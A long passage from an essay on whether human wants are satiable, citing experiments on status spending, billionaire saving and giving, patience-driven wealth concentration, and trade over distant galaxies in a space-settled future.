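Other critics argued that unlimited wants are a founding principle of economics, and that only very strong evidence could overturn it. Bain replies that nobody has produced strong evidence for the principle, and quotes a journal editor who rejected the paper but wrote that very few economists believe in "literal non-satiation". Both sides may be right, because for most purposes economists need to assume only that people would like somewhat more than they have now, which is true of nearly everyone who would like to win $10 million. The abundance argument concerns fortunes so large that economists have rarely had reason to ask whether the principle still holds.

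### Wanting more than others have

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published the best-known survey of positional desires in 1998. They asked staff and students at Harvard to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, and in the other, $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half preferred the lower income and the higher position.

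This is a strong preference if the answers were sincere. Suppose satisfaction depends on the logarithms of a person's income and of its ratio to other people's income. Moving from the second world to the first halves the income but quadruples the ratio, from one half to two. Someone who prefers the first world must therefore give the ratio at least half as much weight as income. But the choice was hypothetical, and people may be less willing to give up $50,000 of real income.

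We can check what people say they want against what they buy. Ori Heffetz (2011) asked Americans how soon they would notice that someone spent more than average on various kinds of goods, and compared the answers with household budgets. More noticeable goods tended to take a larger share of the budget in richer households, though visibility explained at most about a third of the differences between kinds of goods. Imas reports that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in total, but the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. But people may also go to restaurants because they like the food, not just for status.

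Field experiments can separate status from usefulness more clearly. In one by Bursztyn and colleagues (2018), described in *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (Freer, Friedman and colleagues, 2026), people wanted a platinum credit card even when its practical benefits were no better than an ordinary card's, and they used it mostly where others could see it.

Freer and colleagues went further and sold people something with no practical use. They recruited 224 people at the University of Essex, put them in groups of four, and had them earn tokens worth 50 pence each by dragging sliders to the middle of a screen. Participants could spend the tokens on "decals", pictures of the laboratory's logo that disappeared at the end of each round. Decals only counted in a comparison with the other three people's purchases. In half the sessions, everyone could see how many decals each username had bought,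 and in the other half the purchases were anonymous.

During the first ten rounds, people bought no decals about 70% of the time. In the last five, each person could revise their purchase after seeing what the others had bought, and the computer carried out one revision per group. The share of people buying decals roughly doubled as soon as these rounds began, before any revisions, and 64% still bought some in the final round. Showing usernames raised spending by about one token per round in the first ten rounds, which was not a statistically significant increase, but it helped keep spending from falling over time.

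People who spent some but not all of their tokens spent roughly one more token for each extra token that the rest of their group spent on average. How much they had earned made almost no difference. They rarely bought just one decal more than the person below them, as they would have if they had cared only about rank. They also spent less when the others' purchases were more spread out. Freer and colleagues compared seven models. In the one that best fitted these patterns, people compare themselves with each member of the group separately, mind being behind more than they enjoy being ahead, and care less about each further token as the gap widens.

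In the earlier example, two rivals each wanted a larger lead, and their wish to give held them back only if the pain of being behind had a limit. Freer and colleagues illustrate their best-fitting model with a formula that has such a limit. This is mildly encouraging, but they tested only the model's general predictions, over gaps of at most a few dozen tokens, and did not estimate the size of the limit.

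We can also learn little from the experiment about how spending on status changes with wealth, because most people earned between 20 and 30 tokens in the early rounds. The decals were also very cheap. The computer chose one of the fifteen rounds for payment, so spending a 50-pence token cost about 3 pence on average. Freer and colleagues admit that decals are a bland kind of luxury. The fact that people bought them is some evidence of positional desire, though some of the buying may have been out of boredom.

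### Wanting what others cannot get

Imas and Madarász (2024), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, studied the desire to own things that other people want and can't have. In their experiments, people offered more for a product when the experimenters barred more of the other participants from getting it. In auctions, barring some people at random raised the bids of those who remained and increased expected revenue more than adding bidders did.

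Imas writes that people would pay roughly twice as much when they learned that a random group would be excluded, while Chicago Booth, the business school where he works, puts the premium at 50% or more. The participants were anonymous, so they could not use the product to show off, and the exclusion was random, so it gave no hint about quality. They seem simply to have enjoyed having something that others were denied.

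Keeping somebody out takes almost no matter or energy. But an owner who enjoys a galaxy more because others want it and can't have it may refuse to let settlers in, even if the settlers would take nothing from the owner.

Later experiments by Imas and Graelin Mandel suggest that automation weakens the appeal of exclusive goods. People valued a human-made art print 44% more if it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21% more, apparently because they felt a machine could always produce another. If this extends to larger things, a monument built by machines might bring its owner less prestige than a single handmade object. Natural galaxies might keep their appeal, since a copy of Andromeda would not satisfy a buyer who wants the original.

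### What billionaires give

If personal wants fade quickly and altruistic ones do not, the richest people alive should already be giving away a large part of their income. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion in total and give away about $50 billion a year. At a real return of 5%, that wealth would yield $800 billion a year without shrinking, so their giving is roughly 6% of that income and 0.3% of their wealth.

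The $50 billion figure is uncertain. It is based on an estimate that people with more than $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires own about a quarter of that group's wealth, so if they gave in proportion to their assets, they gave about $48 billion. As a rough check, the 50 biggest American donors gave around $16 billion in 2024. About a third of all billionaires live in the United States, so tripling that amount gives a worldwide total of about $48 billion. But some of those donors are not billionaires, many smaller gifts are missing, and billionaires elsewhere may be more or less generous.

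The first calculation assumes that billionaires give the same share of their wealth as people with $30 million, so it can't show whether people give a larger share as they get richer, which is what the abundance argument implies. MacAskill and Moorhouse say separately that wealth and the share people spend on charity are barely correlated today, and that the correlation may even be negative within rich countries. This is closer to the fixed-shares model, in which people give the same percentage of any budget, than to one in which giving eventually takes up most of the budget.

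More recent wealth figures change the result only slightly. The $16 trillion matches the 2025 Forbes list, which had 3,028 people with $16.1 trillion (Fortune, 2025). According to Bernama's *Global Billionaire Wealth Tops US$20 Trillion as Forbes List Hits Record 3,428* (2026), the next year's total was $20.1 trillion. *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino, 2026) reports a different count of $15.1 trillion, a quarter of which belongs to 29 people. Giving of $50 billion would be 5% of a year's return on the larger total and 6.6% on the smaller one. Giving may also have risen, but the Forbes total grew by $4 trillion in one year, eighty times the estimated gifts. Some of that growth came from about 400 newcomers to the list.

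MacAskill and Moorhouse add the caveat that billionaires probably reinvest most of their returns, so gifts may make up 20% to 50% of the money they spend or give away. With $50 billion a year in gifts, they would spend $200 billion on themselves if the share is 20% and $50 billion if it is 50%. Leaving taxes aside, they would keep between $550 billion and $700 billion of the $800 billion.

With this caveat, billionaires look much more generous relative to what they spend on themselves. They give away a fifth to a half of their total outgoings, and few people would call a household selfish for doing the same. But they keep the largest part of their income rather than giving it away or spending it on themselves. Whether they count for or against the abundance argument depends mostly on why they keep it.

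### Why the rich keep so much

People who earn more over their lives save a larger share of their income. Straub (2019) estimates from American household data that a 10% rise in long-run earning power raises spending during working life by only about 7%. If this pattern continued indefinitely, someone whose earning power rose a thousandfold would spend about 126 times as much, and the share of income they spent would fall to about an eighth of its earlier level. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds that far, but even a fairly slow decline in the share spent would eventually leave nearly all of a large fortune unspent.

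Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, tested several explanations against American household surveys from 1983 to 1995. The standard explanation is that people save to spend the money later, in retirement or an emergency. Carroll found that the richest 1% held far more wealth relative to their income than this could explain, even assuming they cared about the future as much as the present.

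People saving for their own old age should also run their wealth down before they die. They can do this safely by buying an annuity, which pays an income for life. On average, households over 65 held about 55% of their wealth in annuities, counting state pensions and the value of their homes. The richest 1% held only 10%, and their wealth did not noticeably fall as they got older. Carroll notes that annuity markets work poorly and that rich people may want cash for expensive medical treatment, but the richest households probably did not need all of their money for that.

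The very rich do not seem to save mainly for their children. Only 2% of the richest 1% called leaving an inheritance their most important reason for saving, and only 4% put it among their top five. Eight wealthy people discussed their saving for three hours in a focus group, and none mentioned leaving an inheritance. Essentially none of the rich old people without children said that they usually spent more than their income, though they should have less reason to hold on to their money. Tax records of people who died in 1982 show that those without children left almost as much on average as those with children.

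Carroll's samples of rich, elderly and childless people were very small, and people may leave money to their children without thinking of it as a reason for saving. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that people would have used around half of what they leave to their heirs if they had lived longer. That implies the other half is intentional, so heirs probably do matter to many savers, but they don't seem to be the main reason the largest fortunes keep growing.

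### A model in which wealth is valued for itself

Carroll thinks the simplest explanation is that rich people like having wealth, or like something that comes with it. In one version of the model, a person divides their lifetime wealth between spending, c, and wealth that they keep, k. Their satisfaction is

U = −1/c + ln(k + 1).

The marginal utility of spending c is 1/c², and that of keeping k is 1/(k + 1). Spending's marginal utility starts higher but falls faster. The person therefore spends everything until their wealth reaches 1 unit, and then keeps an ever larger share.

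| Lifetime wealth | Amount spent | Amount kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 109 | 10 | 99 | 91% |
| 10,099 | 100 | 9,999 | 99% |

As a person's wealth grows without limit, the share they keep rather than spend approaches 100%. Carroll points out that even a modest fondness for wealth is enough to cause this, provided that it fades more slowly than the pleasure of spending.

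However, the desire to keep wealth fades in this model, so it would eventually give way to a linear wish to do good. Suppose each unit given away always adds one millionth of a unit of satisfaction. The person would then stop spending at 1,000 units and stop accumulating at about 1 million. With a billion units, they would give away 99.9%. On this account, today's billionaires may give little because they are not yet rich enough, which would not refute the abundance argument.

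Some of what looks like saving is collecting. Carroll observes that most of the luxuries people associate with the very rich, such as art, jewellery, estates and sports teams, are assets that keep their value. When Bill Gates was worth an estimated $40 billion, assuming a 10% return, he would have had to spend more than $10 million a day on things that don't last to stop getting richer. A billionaire who buys a tenth house barely reduces their wealth, and may want it for the same reason a collector would want a tenth galaxy.

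### Power, status and later giving

Rich people have given other reasons for accumulating money. The oil magnate H. L. Hunt called money "a way of keeping score", and Cornelius Vanderbilt, who made his fortune in shipping and railways, said that anyone who gives away their surplus money gives away control. Others have said that they were building a fortune to give it away. Carroll argues that all these motives have the same effect on saving, so researchers can't use data on saving to distinguish between them.

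People's reasons for accumulating wealth would have very different effects in a world millions of times richer. Someone who uses money to measure their success against others may be satisfied with a small lead, or may spend without limit to keep up with a close rival. Someone who wants power may need only enough wealth to influence the people around them, unless those people are getting richer too. If someone is saving to give later, their wealth will eventually go to other people, as the abundance argument predicts.

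Saving now to give later can make sense, since a growing fortune will pay for larger gifts. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie gave away more than 90% of his fortune before he died, and a survey of his giving in one year early in his career would have missed nearly all of it. Carroll mentions several universities and foundations that exist because of such donors, but advises scepticism about rich people who say philanthropy was their purpose all along.

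Current totals suggest that most billionaires are not following Carnegie's example. If each held a fortune of the same size for 30 years and then gave away 90% of it, with these final gifts spread evenly over time, total giving would be 3% of their wealth each year, or about $480 billion on $16 trillion. That is nearly ten times the estimate of current giving. The comparison is rough, because the estimate may leave out gifts made in wills, and many large fortunes are too new for their owners to have reached the age at which Carnegie gave most. If a wave of very large gifts is coming, it should appear over the next few decades.

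### Why today's rich may be a poor guide

In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would find that extra wealth soon stops adding much satisfaction, since nobody has much use for a thousandth horse. They might conclude that anyone a hundred times richer would run out of personal wants. But a middle-class American today probably lives better than someone with any number of horses and nothing else, because the American can buy so many other things.

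In Trammell's model, a person spreads their spending evenly over a range of products, none of which can fully replace another. The marginal utility of spending depends on how much they spend on each product, not on their total spending. If their wealth and the range of products both double, an extra dollar is worth as much to them as before.

Suppose a person can buy 100 products, the marginal utility of each is 1/s², where s is the number of dollars spent on it, and a dollar given away always adds one millionth of a unit of satisfaction. The person will spend $1,000 on each product, or $100,000 in total, before giving anything away. With 200 products, they will spend $200,000 first. If their wealth grows a millionfold, from $100,000 to $100 billion, and there are still only 100 products, they will give away all but a millionth of it. But if the number of products also grows a millionfold,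 they will give away nothing.

Trammell warns that models without new products overstate how far growth will lead people to shift from consumption to other things (abstract of a 2023 paper, in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods*, 2023). He made a similar point in his exchange with Imas, where he said that today's rich show what people do with a large budget when they can buy the products of 2026. People may do something very different with a large budget when they can buy the products of a far more advanced civilisation.

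Trammell finds some support for the model in a puzzle about how people invest. They accept much lower returns in exchange for safety, as if extra money would quickly matter less to them as they got richer. Yet they also save for a future in which they expect to be richer anyway, as if extra money would still matter to them then. New products could explain both, because a windfall today would quickly run into diminishing returns, while the same money in thirty years would have more uses. But he mentions two other possible explanations, that people may expect to develop more expensive habits or to need more money to keep up with others who are getting richer. Needing to keep up with others would make the future more competitive without making it more enjoyable.

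The argument has limits at the largest scale, because a civilisation that had already invented nearly everything worth having would no longer be adding new products, and further wealth would again bring diminishing returns. New products could also make gifts more valuable, because recipients would have better things to buy.

Some of the products that could support open-ended personal desires don't exist yet. No billionaire can buy a thousand extra years of bliss or a million happy copies of themselves, so we can't tell from billionaires' spending whether they would want such things without limit. Their giving is already modest, and these products would tempt them to spend more on themselves instead. Even a person who gives generously today because there is little else to do with the money might give less once such purchases were possible.

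Billionaires may also have a stronger taste for wealth than most people would have with the same money, since many of them became rich partly because they wanted to and kept going long after they had enough. Carroll suspects that the rest of us would behave much as they do if we were as rich, but the lottery answers suggest otherwise, as most people asked for $10 million or less. If Bain and Bongiorno's respondents meant what they said, most people may want little from the cosmos. Who ends up owning it would then matter more, because even a minority with open-ended desires could have a large effect if they owned most of the resources.

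## How a minority with open-ended desires could come to own most resources

If most people want as little as the lottery answers suggest, and everyone kept an equal share of the cosmos, people with modest wants would control most of it. But resources could move, without any theft, towards people who always have a use for more, because they may save more, accept bigger gambles and buy what others are glad to sell.

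### Saving

Suppose a group owns 1% of all wealth, and its wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's. It starts with 1 unit for every 99 that the others own. This ratio rises by about 1% a year, so after t years it is e^(0.01t)/99. The group owns half of everything when the ratio reaches 1, which gives

t = ln(99)/0.01 ≈ 460 years.

After another 460 years, the group owns 99%. A group that started with only a millionth of all wealth would own half after about 1,400 years, and a single person who started with an equal share among 8.2 billion people would own half after about 2,300. The size of the growth gap matters more than the starting share. The 1% group takes 4,600 years to own half if the gap is a tenth of a percentage point, and 46 years if it is ten points. Even the longest of these periods is far shorter than a ship's journey to the Andromeda galaxy would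 be.

Differences in patience are one source of such a gap. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that society would eventually divide into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved this for an economy with finitely many households that cannot borrow, and showed that the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time. The others can still live on their wages, but would have none if machines did all the work.

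People whose wants fade slowly can become richer than others even if they are no more patient. Suppose two people both earn 5% a year on their wealth, and both count satisfaction a year from now as worth 1% less than satisfaction today. They benefit from saving more until their marginal utility is falling by about 4% a year. If marginal utility is 1/c, where c is yearly spending, then spending must grow by 4% a year. If it is 1/c², growth of 2% is enough. For people who live entirely off their wealth, wealth grows at the same rate as spending, so the wealth of the person whose wants fade more slowly grows two percentage points a year faster. That person spends 1% of their wealth each year, while the other spends 3%. A group of people with the slower-fading wants would go from 1% of all wealth to half in about 230 years. Someone with a linear preference would put off all spending for as long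 as they could earn more than 1%.

### Why this has not happened already

One way a minority could come to own most resources is if capital stops needing workers. Trammell and Patel point out that a third hammer adds little when people have only two hands. As the rich accumulated capital, each unit of it earned less and wages rose, which limited inequality from this source. They expect this limit to disappear once robots can do all the work, because robots will stay useful however many there are. Nearly everything would then go to those among the richest at the time of the change who save most and invest for the long run. Introducing the essay he wrote with Trammell, Patel said that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would probably end up "controlling all the galaxies".

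Another reason is that owners die, and their heirs may be less patient. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, modelled an economy in which some people die each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random. In their model, more patient people are richer on average, but they don't end up with everything.

Trammell calls such losses dissipation shocks, a term that also appears in formal models of wealth such as *Uneven Growth* (2022). His examples are heirs who squander a fortune and foundations that spend it. If a shock broke up each of the group's fortunes once a century on average and scattered the money among everyone else, the group would lose about 1% of its wealth a year, which would cancel the whole advantage in the 460-year example. Much longer lives would prevent many of these shocks, as would trusts run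 by AI systems that never depart from the founder's instructions.

Newcomers can also limit the concentration of wealth. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy that new people keep entering with no wealth. Depending on the conditions, the most patient people either own all the capital or share it with less patient people. But people who arrive with nothing have to earn before they can save, so newcomers would do little to limit concentration in a world where people are no longer paid to work.

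### Gambles on distant galaxies

In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that even an extremely advanced civilisation might not be certain, before arriving, whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. People with fading wants will be less willing to risk travelling to a galaxy that is already taken, and Forethought's essay on moral public goods gives this as a reason they may end up controlling few resources.

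Suppose owners can stake any part of their wealth on expeditions that have a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. As in the earlier bet on galaxies, a person with a linear preference stakes everything every time. After ten rounds they own 6.2 times their starting wealth on average, but they have a 99.4% chance of owning nothing. A person whose satisfaction is logarithmic stakes a fifth of their wealth each time and ends up with 1.5 times their starting wealth on average.

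The linear group's outcome depends on whether its members win and lose together. If a million collectors send expeditions whose results are independent, about 6,000 of them win all ten times. The group then owns about six times what it started with, although nearly all its members are ruined. If the results all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether aliens are common, the group has a 99.4% chance of losing everything.

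Linear preferences are therefore a handicap when bets are repeated and shared. *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (2023) recalls John Kelly's 1956 finding that a person whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth would choose the betting strategy that builds the most wealth in the long run. By contrast, *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) concludes that in a growing economy with complete markets, where people can trade every risk, the investor who is effectively less averse to risk survives in the long run. The difference probably comes largely from saving, since people whose marginal utility falls slowly also save more when they expect to get richer.

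Some risks in space are probably independent and others shared. Two galaxies in opposite directions may have quite separate histories, but a mistaken belief about how often life arises would affect every expedition. Willingness to gamble should help people with open-ended wants if they spread their bets, but it is a less dependable route to ownership than saving.

### Selling what one hardly values

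Trade could work much faster than either. Someone who wants a comfortable life near the Sun has little use for a galaxy that no one can reach for millions of years. If they count each year as worth even 0.01% less than the year before, then owning Andromeda in 2.5 million years is worth less than one part in 10¹⁰⁸ of owning it today, so they should be willing to sell it for almost nothing.

Suppose everyone starts with 2.4 galaxies and an equal share of the Sun's output, and one person in a hundred is a collector. Each collector offers half of their share of the Sun, split equally among 99 other people, in return for all their galaxies. Each seller gets about 0.5% more sunlight and gives up something they never expected to use, while the collector ends up with 240 galaxies. Everyone prefers the result, and 1% of the population owns every remote galaxy once the contracts are signed.

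MacAskill and Moorhouse mention in passing that trade might let people who don't discount the future gain control of it much faster than saving would. Forethought also expects people with fading preferences to trade most of their resources to people with linear ones, partly because the first group would prefer a guaranteed resource near Earth to a larger one that may already belong to someone else.

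The price would depend on the number of buyers. A lone collector might get galaxies for almost nothing, but a thousand collectors would bid against one another, and sellers who understood this could hold out for much more. Altruists who wanted to fill galaxies with happy people would also bid. The remote galaxies would then go to collectors and altruists roughly in proportion to the nearby resources each group could offer. Some sellers might also care enough about what happens in their galaxies to refuse certain buyers or set conditions on the sale.

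### Wanting wealth for itself

Dwarkesh Patel raised the problem in a recorded discussion with Imas and Trammell in June 2026. He suggested that competition among AI systems, or among firms that use them, will favour those that want to grow. An agent that saves more and always wants more computing power will end up with more resources than one that likes to spend on human services, even if no AI attacks anyone. He thought some people already behave this way. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, hires martial-arts instructors but leaves most of his fortune in Meta, where it compounds and pays for data centres.

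Trammell replied that a taste for human services is separate from a desire that never fades. Suppose one person insists on a human therapist and another is happy with an AI. If both tire equally quickly of the things machines can provide, neither has more reason to save than the other. But if one never tires of these things, because they want to explore the universe or keep enlarging their mind, that person will save more and eventually own most of the wealth.

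Imas objected that if many people have all the capital they want, the return on it will fall, and the rich will have less reason to invest and more reason to spend. He also thought that people rarely want wealth purely for its own sake and mostly accumulate it to win the admiration of their peers. His example was the great industrialists of the past, who ended up building libraries.

The objection about returns is weakest for people with open-ended desires. Trammell pointed out that if each robot could build a hundred more in a year while the number of ballet performances stayed the same, the return would be enormous measured in robots but could be much lower measured in performances. Someone saving for the ballet might well stop, but someone who wants robots or galaxies would keep saving.

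Patel answered that the industrialists who funded libraries gave their money away because they were going to die and cared more about the game of accumulating it than about their heirs having it. He also said their heirs were worse investors. He later added that the Rockefellers' descendants might be trillionaires if the family had been able to own a slice of the whole economy, which was very hard before index funds. He thought a couple of people or machines with an insatiable desire to accumulate would be enough, because their part of the economy would outgrow the rest. Imas did not dispute this. His account of ordinary motives may be right about nearly everyone, but the 460-year calculation requires only that 1% be exceptions.

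Trammell went further and said that such exceptions exist now and have existed before. In his view, some people would have liked to live forever and fill the universe with monuments to themselves, and only dissipation shocks kept them from taking over the economy. He also listed people who want wealth for other ends, such as those seeking political, philosophical or religious influence, which can turn into an arms race, and utilitarians who would use wealth to create new happy beings. Patel thought that whether the accumulators would dominate did not depend on what they were greedy for.

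### The case that selection favours altruists

If the motive makes no difference, altruists could come to own most resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that they probably would, or at least that whoever did would have fairly good values. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, reconstructs the argument and criticises each step.

Christiano argued that evolution does not favour selfishness as such. A person who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive, gather resources and fend off rivals as a person who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. Selfish drives did well in the past because animals don't plan backwards from distant goals and parents cannot pass on their values intact. Neither reason would apply to machines that plan well and copy their values exactly. "What natural selection selects for is patience,"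 he wrote, so in a thousand years the most influential people will be those who cared today about what happens then. He expected preferences about one's own life to die out, leaving preferences about society over the longest timescales, which he thought look much like the moral views people already profess. He guessed that a future built on a mixture of these preferences would be perhaps ten times worse than one built on his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

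Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, argued in 2012 that altruists need not lose a race for territory by stopping to make people happy. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at the same time, one that wants only to spread and one that wants the stars to support happy lives. The second can send the same fast, self-copying probes as the first and postpone everything else until the probes have reached the most distant galaxies. Its probes need only carry some extra instructions about what to do afterwards, which might slow them by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, they would fall a hundredth of a light year behind and arrive about four days late.

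The expansion of space limits how far anyone can travel, so the race ends before that small handicap matters, though in an endless universe it would eventually be decisive. Mutation is a smaller danger for probes than for animals, because computers can compare copies and correct errors. The plan still requires the altruists to be as ruthless as their rivals about fuel and speed for billions of years, and to be able to defend what they have claimed.

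Crawford's main objection is that altruists are not the only people who care about the distant future. He models groups whose shares change according to how quickly they spread, using the same arithmetic as the saving example. In one run, altruists start at 1% of the population and fanatics at 0.2%. The altruists spread at a rate of 1.5, the fanatics at 1.8 and everyone else at 1. The altruists' share rises to about 20% and then declines. By that point, the fanatics are already half the population.

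Crawford concedes that no single fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead for long. Altruists may also reason better and cooperate more readily, but they will hesitate to take drastic and irreversible steps for fear of being wrong, and fanatics mostly won't. He concludes that nobody can say with confidence who would win.

Crawford is writing about religious and political fanatics, but the point also applies to collectors. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that altruists have a motive to save, since waiting lets them help more people, and that some might have more children for the same reason. But they argue that a completely selfish person can also care as much about their own life in ten thousand years as about tomorrow. Christiano is confident that self-interest would die out, but this assumes that self-interested people die. If they can live indefinitely, selection for patience no longer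 removes them.

### A patient altruist and a patient collector

While both are still accumulating wealth, an altruist and a collector do the same things. If they save equally and earn the same returns, the ratio between their fortunes stays constant, even as both grow far richer than everyone else. Suppose altruists start with 1% of all wealth, collectors with 2%, and people who save less with the other 97%. Altruists would eventually own about a third of everything and collectors about two thirds. Their final shares would depend on how much each group started with and on small differences in how they behave.

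Some of those differences favour the collector. Altruists see people in need now, and each gift slows the growth of their fund. If altruists owned 99% of all wealth and gave away 1% a year for others to consume, while collectors gave nothing, the collectors would catch up in 460 years. The altruists' disadvantage would shrink if poverty disappeared. Collectors also enjoy their possessions while they hold them, so even an impatient collector may be happy to keep them, whereas an altruist who wants to create happy lives gets nothing until the money is spent.

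Other differences favour the altruist. A collector needs to own the galaxies personally, but altruists don't mind who does the good, so they can pool their resources, leave them to a trustworthy successor and send separate expeditions without caring whose succeeds. Their preferences may also stay closer to linear over a very large range, which would make them more willing to save. And collectors who really want to outdo each other may spend their wealth on monuments, and so lose ground to anyone, altruist or not, who keeps their own stars.

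None of these differences looks large enough to decide the outcome in general. Selection is a fairly good reason to expect people with satiable wants to lose influence if nothing interferes, but very little reason to expect altruists in particular to gain it.

### What would stop the process

A tax could hold the group's share down. Trammell and Patel argue that unless the rich become unprecedentedly generous, a global and highly progressive tax on capital or on income from it will be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Even a flat tax has a strong effect if everyone gets an equal part of the revenue. Suppose the fast-growing group is 1% of the population and owns a share s of all wealth, and the tax is 1% of wealth a year. The group's share then changes each year by

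0.01s(1 − s) − 0.01(s − 0.01).

The first part is the gain from growing faster, and the second is the tax the group pays minus what it gets back. They cancel when s is 10%, so the group's share stops growing there instead of approaching 100%. With a 2% tax it stops at about 2%, but with a 0.5% tax it still reaches 51%.

If some of the accumulators are AI systems that own themselves, governments must also decide how much to tax them. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest, and find that the best tax rate depends on how much humans discount the future. Distance would also make taxes hard to enforce. Reaching Andromeda would take at least 2.5 million years, so any tax on owners that far away would have to be built into the machinery that settlers took with them.

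Governments could also limit ownership directly. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying large-scale settlement of space and restricting grabs for resources beyond Earth, because how countries, companies or individuals divide them could have very long-lasting effects. A cap on how many galaxies one person may own would stop a collector, unless the collector made copies of themselves and claimed a quota for each.

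If resources were divided early and permanently, people with open-ended desires could increase their share much less by saving and gambling. It has become easier to imagine such a division lasting. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* counts such institutions, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings among the events that could have extremely lasting effects, and considers a number of these fairly likely within our lifetimes. But a permanent division would have to forbid sales as well as theft, because otherwise satiable people could sell their galaxies. Many of them would resent the ban, since it would stop them from trading galaxies they had no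 use for in return for things they wanted.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, names three conditions that could each, in principle, stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and weapons technology that favours defence so heavily that communities can ignore their rivals. A world government could tax or cap wealth, but it would have to last, and even a million years is a small part of the time available. Coordination can work without a central authority, as in Assadi's example of the Turkish fishing town of Alanya, where licensed fishers drew lots for numbered spots and moved along one place each day. Strong defences would protect a community with satiable desires from conquest, but its members could still choose to sell their resources.

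Selection may also have too little time to work. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if people make the major decisions soon and those decisions persist, patient savers won't have had the centuries they need. Those decisions would preserve the balance of power at the time. If today's owners divided the galaxies in proportion to their wealth, people with an unusually strong taste for accumulation would probably start with a large share. If everyone alive got one vote, or one equal claim that they could not sell, people with modest wants would probably have most of the influence.

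## What trade and joint agreements could change

People who own galaxies can make deals about how to use them. These deals could help altruists even if collectors and rivals own most of the cosmos, and could stop rivals from wasting their resources. How much a deal achieves depends on how quickly each side's desire for more fades as it gets more, and on whether anyone can enforce the deal.

### Modest wants and open-ended ones

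*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes a deal between two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the same cause if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for something they care about much more, and both think the world is better for it. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that differences in the parties' moral views make possible. He includes deals in which only one side has a moral motive, as when Victoria pays someone to give up meat. An altruist who pays a collector to let happy people live in a galaxy would be making this second kind of deal.

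The gains from trade are largest when one side's wants are satiable. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people have common-sense values, while a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy within reach. Each group would have nearly everything it wanted, although the first would hold only one galaxy in 20 billion.

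A footnote to *Stratified Utopia* gives a numerical example of a similar swap. One group values all the resources near Earth at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, and the other group values them the opposite way round. Each group gets 50.5 if they split both kinds equally, but 100 out of a possible 101 if each takes only the kind it prefers. The swap fails when both sides want the same thing near Earth. One example in the essay is the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque had to make way for it.

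Satiable people also have less reason to fight over the division. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* considers two parties who start with equal resources and expect the total to grow a thousandfold. Suppose each can accept half or fight for 90%, and the loser keeps only what it started with. For a party with logarithmic preferences, half is a gain of 6.9 units and 90% is a gain of 7.5, so fighting is worthwhile only with a 92% chance of winning, compared with 56% for a party with linear preferences.

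All of this holds whatever the linear group wants. People with modest wants can sell their galaxies to builders of shrines as easily as to altruists, and be just as content with the price. What happens to most of the cosmos would then depend on the linear groups and the deals they make with one another.

### Two groups that both want more

Suppose one person wants as much pleasure in the universe as possible, another wants as much freedom, and each owns a galaxy. Each could change their galaxy slightly to suit the other. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* points out that this trade would only double what each had, even if both galaxies somehow gave each person 99.999% of what they could hope for.

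A party with a smaller share could, in principle, gain more. Someone who owns 1% of the galaxies would be a hundred times better off if the other 99% also served their aims perfectly. That would require a use of resources that was nearly ideal for everybody, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a hybrid good. Forethought doubts that a hybrid good usually exists for as many as a hundred different sets of values.

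A collector and an altruist might find a hybrid good more easily than two altruists. If the collector cares only about holding the title to a galaxy, the altruist can fill it with happy people, and both get full use of it. But if the collector wants to turn the galaxy into shrines or copies of themselves, nothing is left for anyone else to use.

Similar aims can even make trade harder. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie and Bob both value worship but worship different deities, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob could each gain more from a deal with Claudia than from one with each other, because no act of worship can honour both deities. Two people who each want the universe filled with shrines to themselves would also find it hard to trade with each other.

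*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) shows how people's willingness to compromise depends on how they value additional resources. If returns diminish, half the cosmos for certain is better than a coin toss for all of it. If the value of a happy mind rises with the square of the matter in it, the coin toss is worth M²/2 on average, where M is all the available matter, and the certain half is worth only M²/4. Tomasik thinks such preferences are rare. If preferences are linear, the two options are worth the same. Two linear groups that cannot find a hybrid good therefore gain little from a peaceful division beyond avoiding the losses of a fight.

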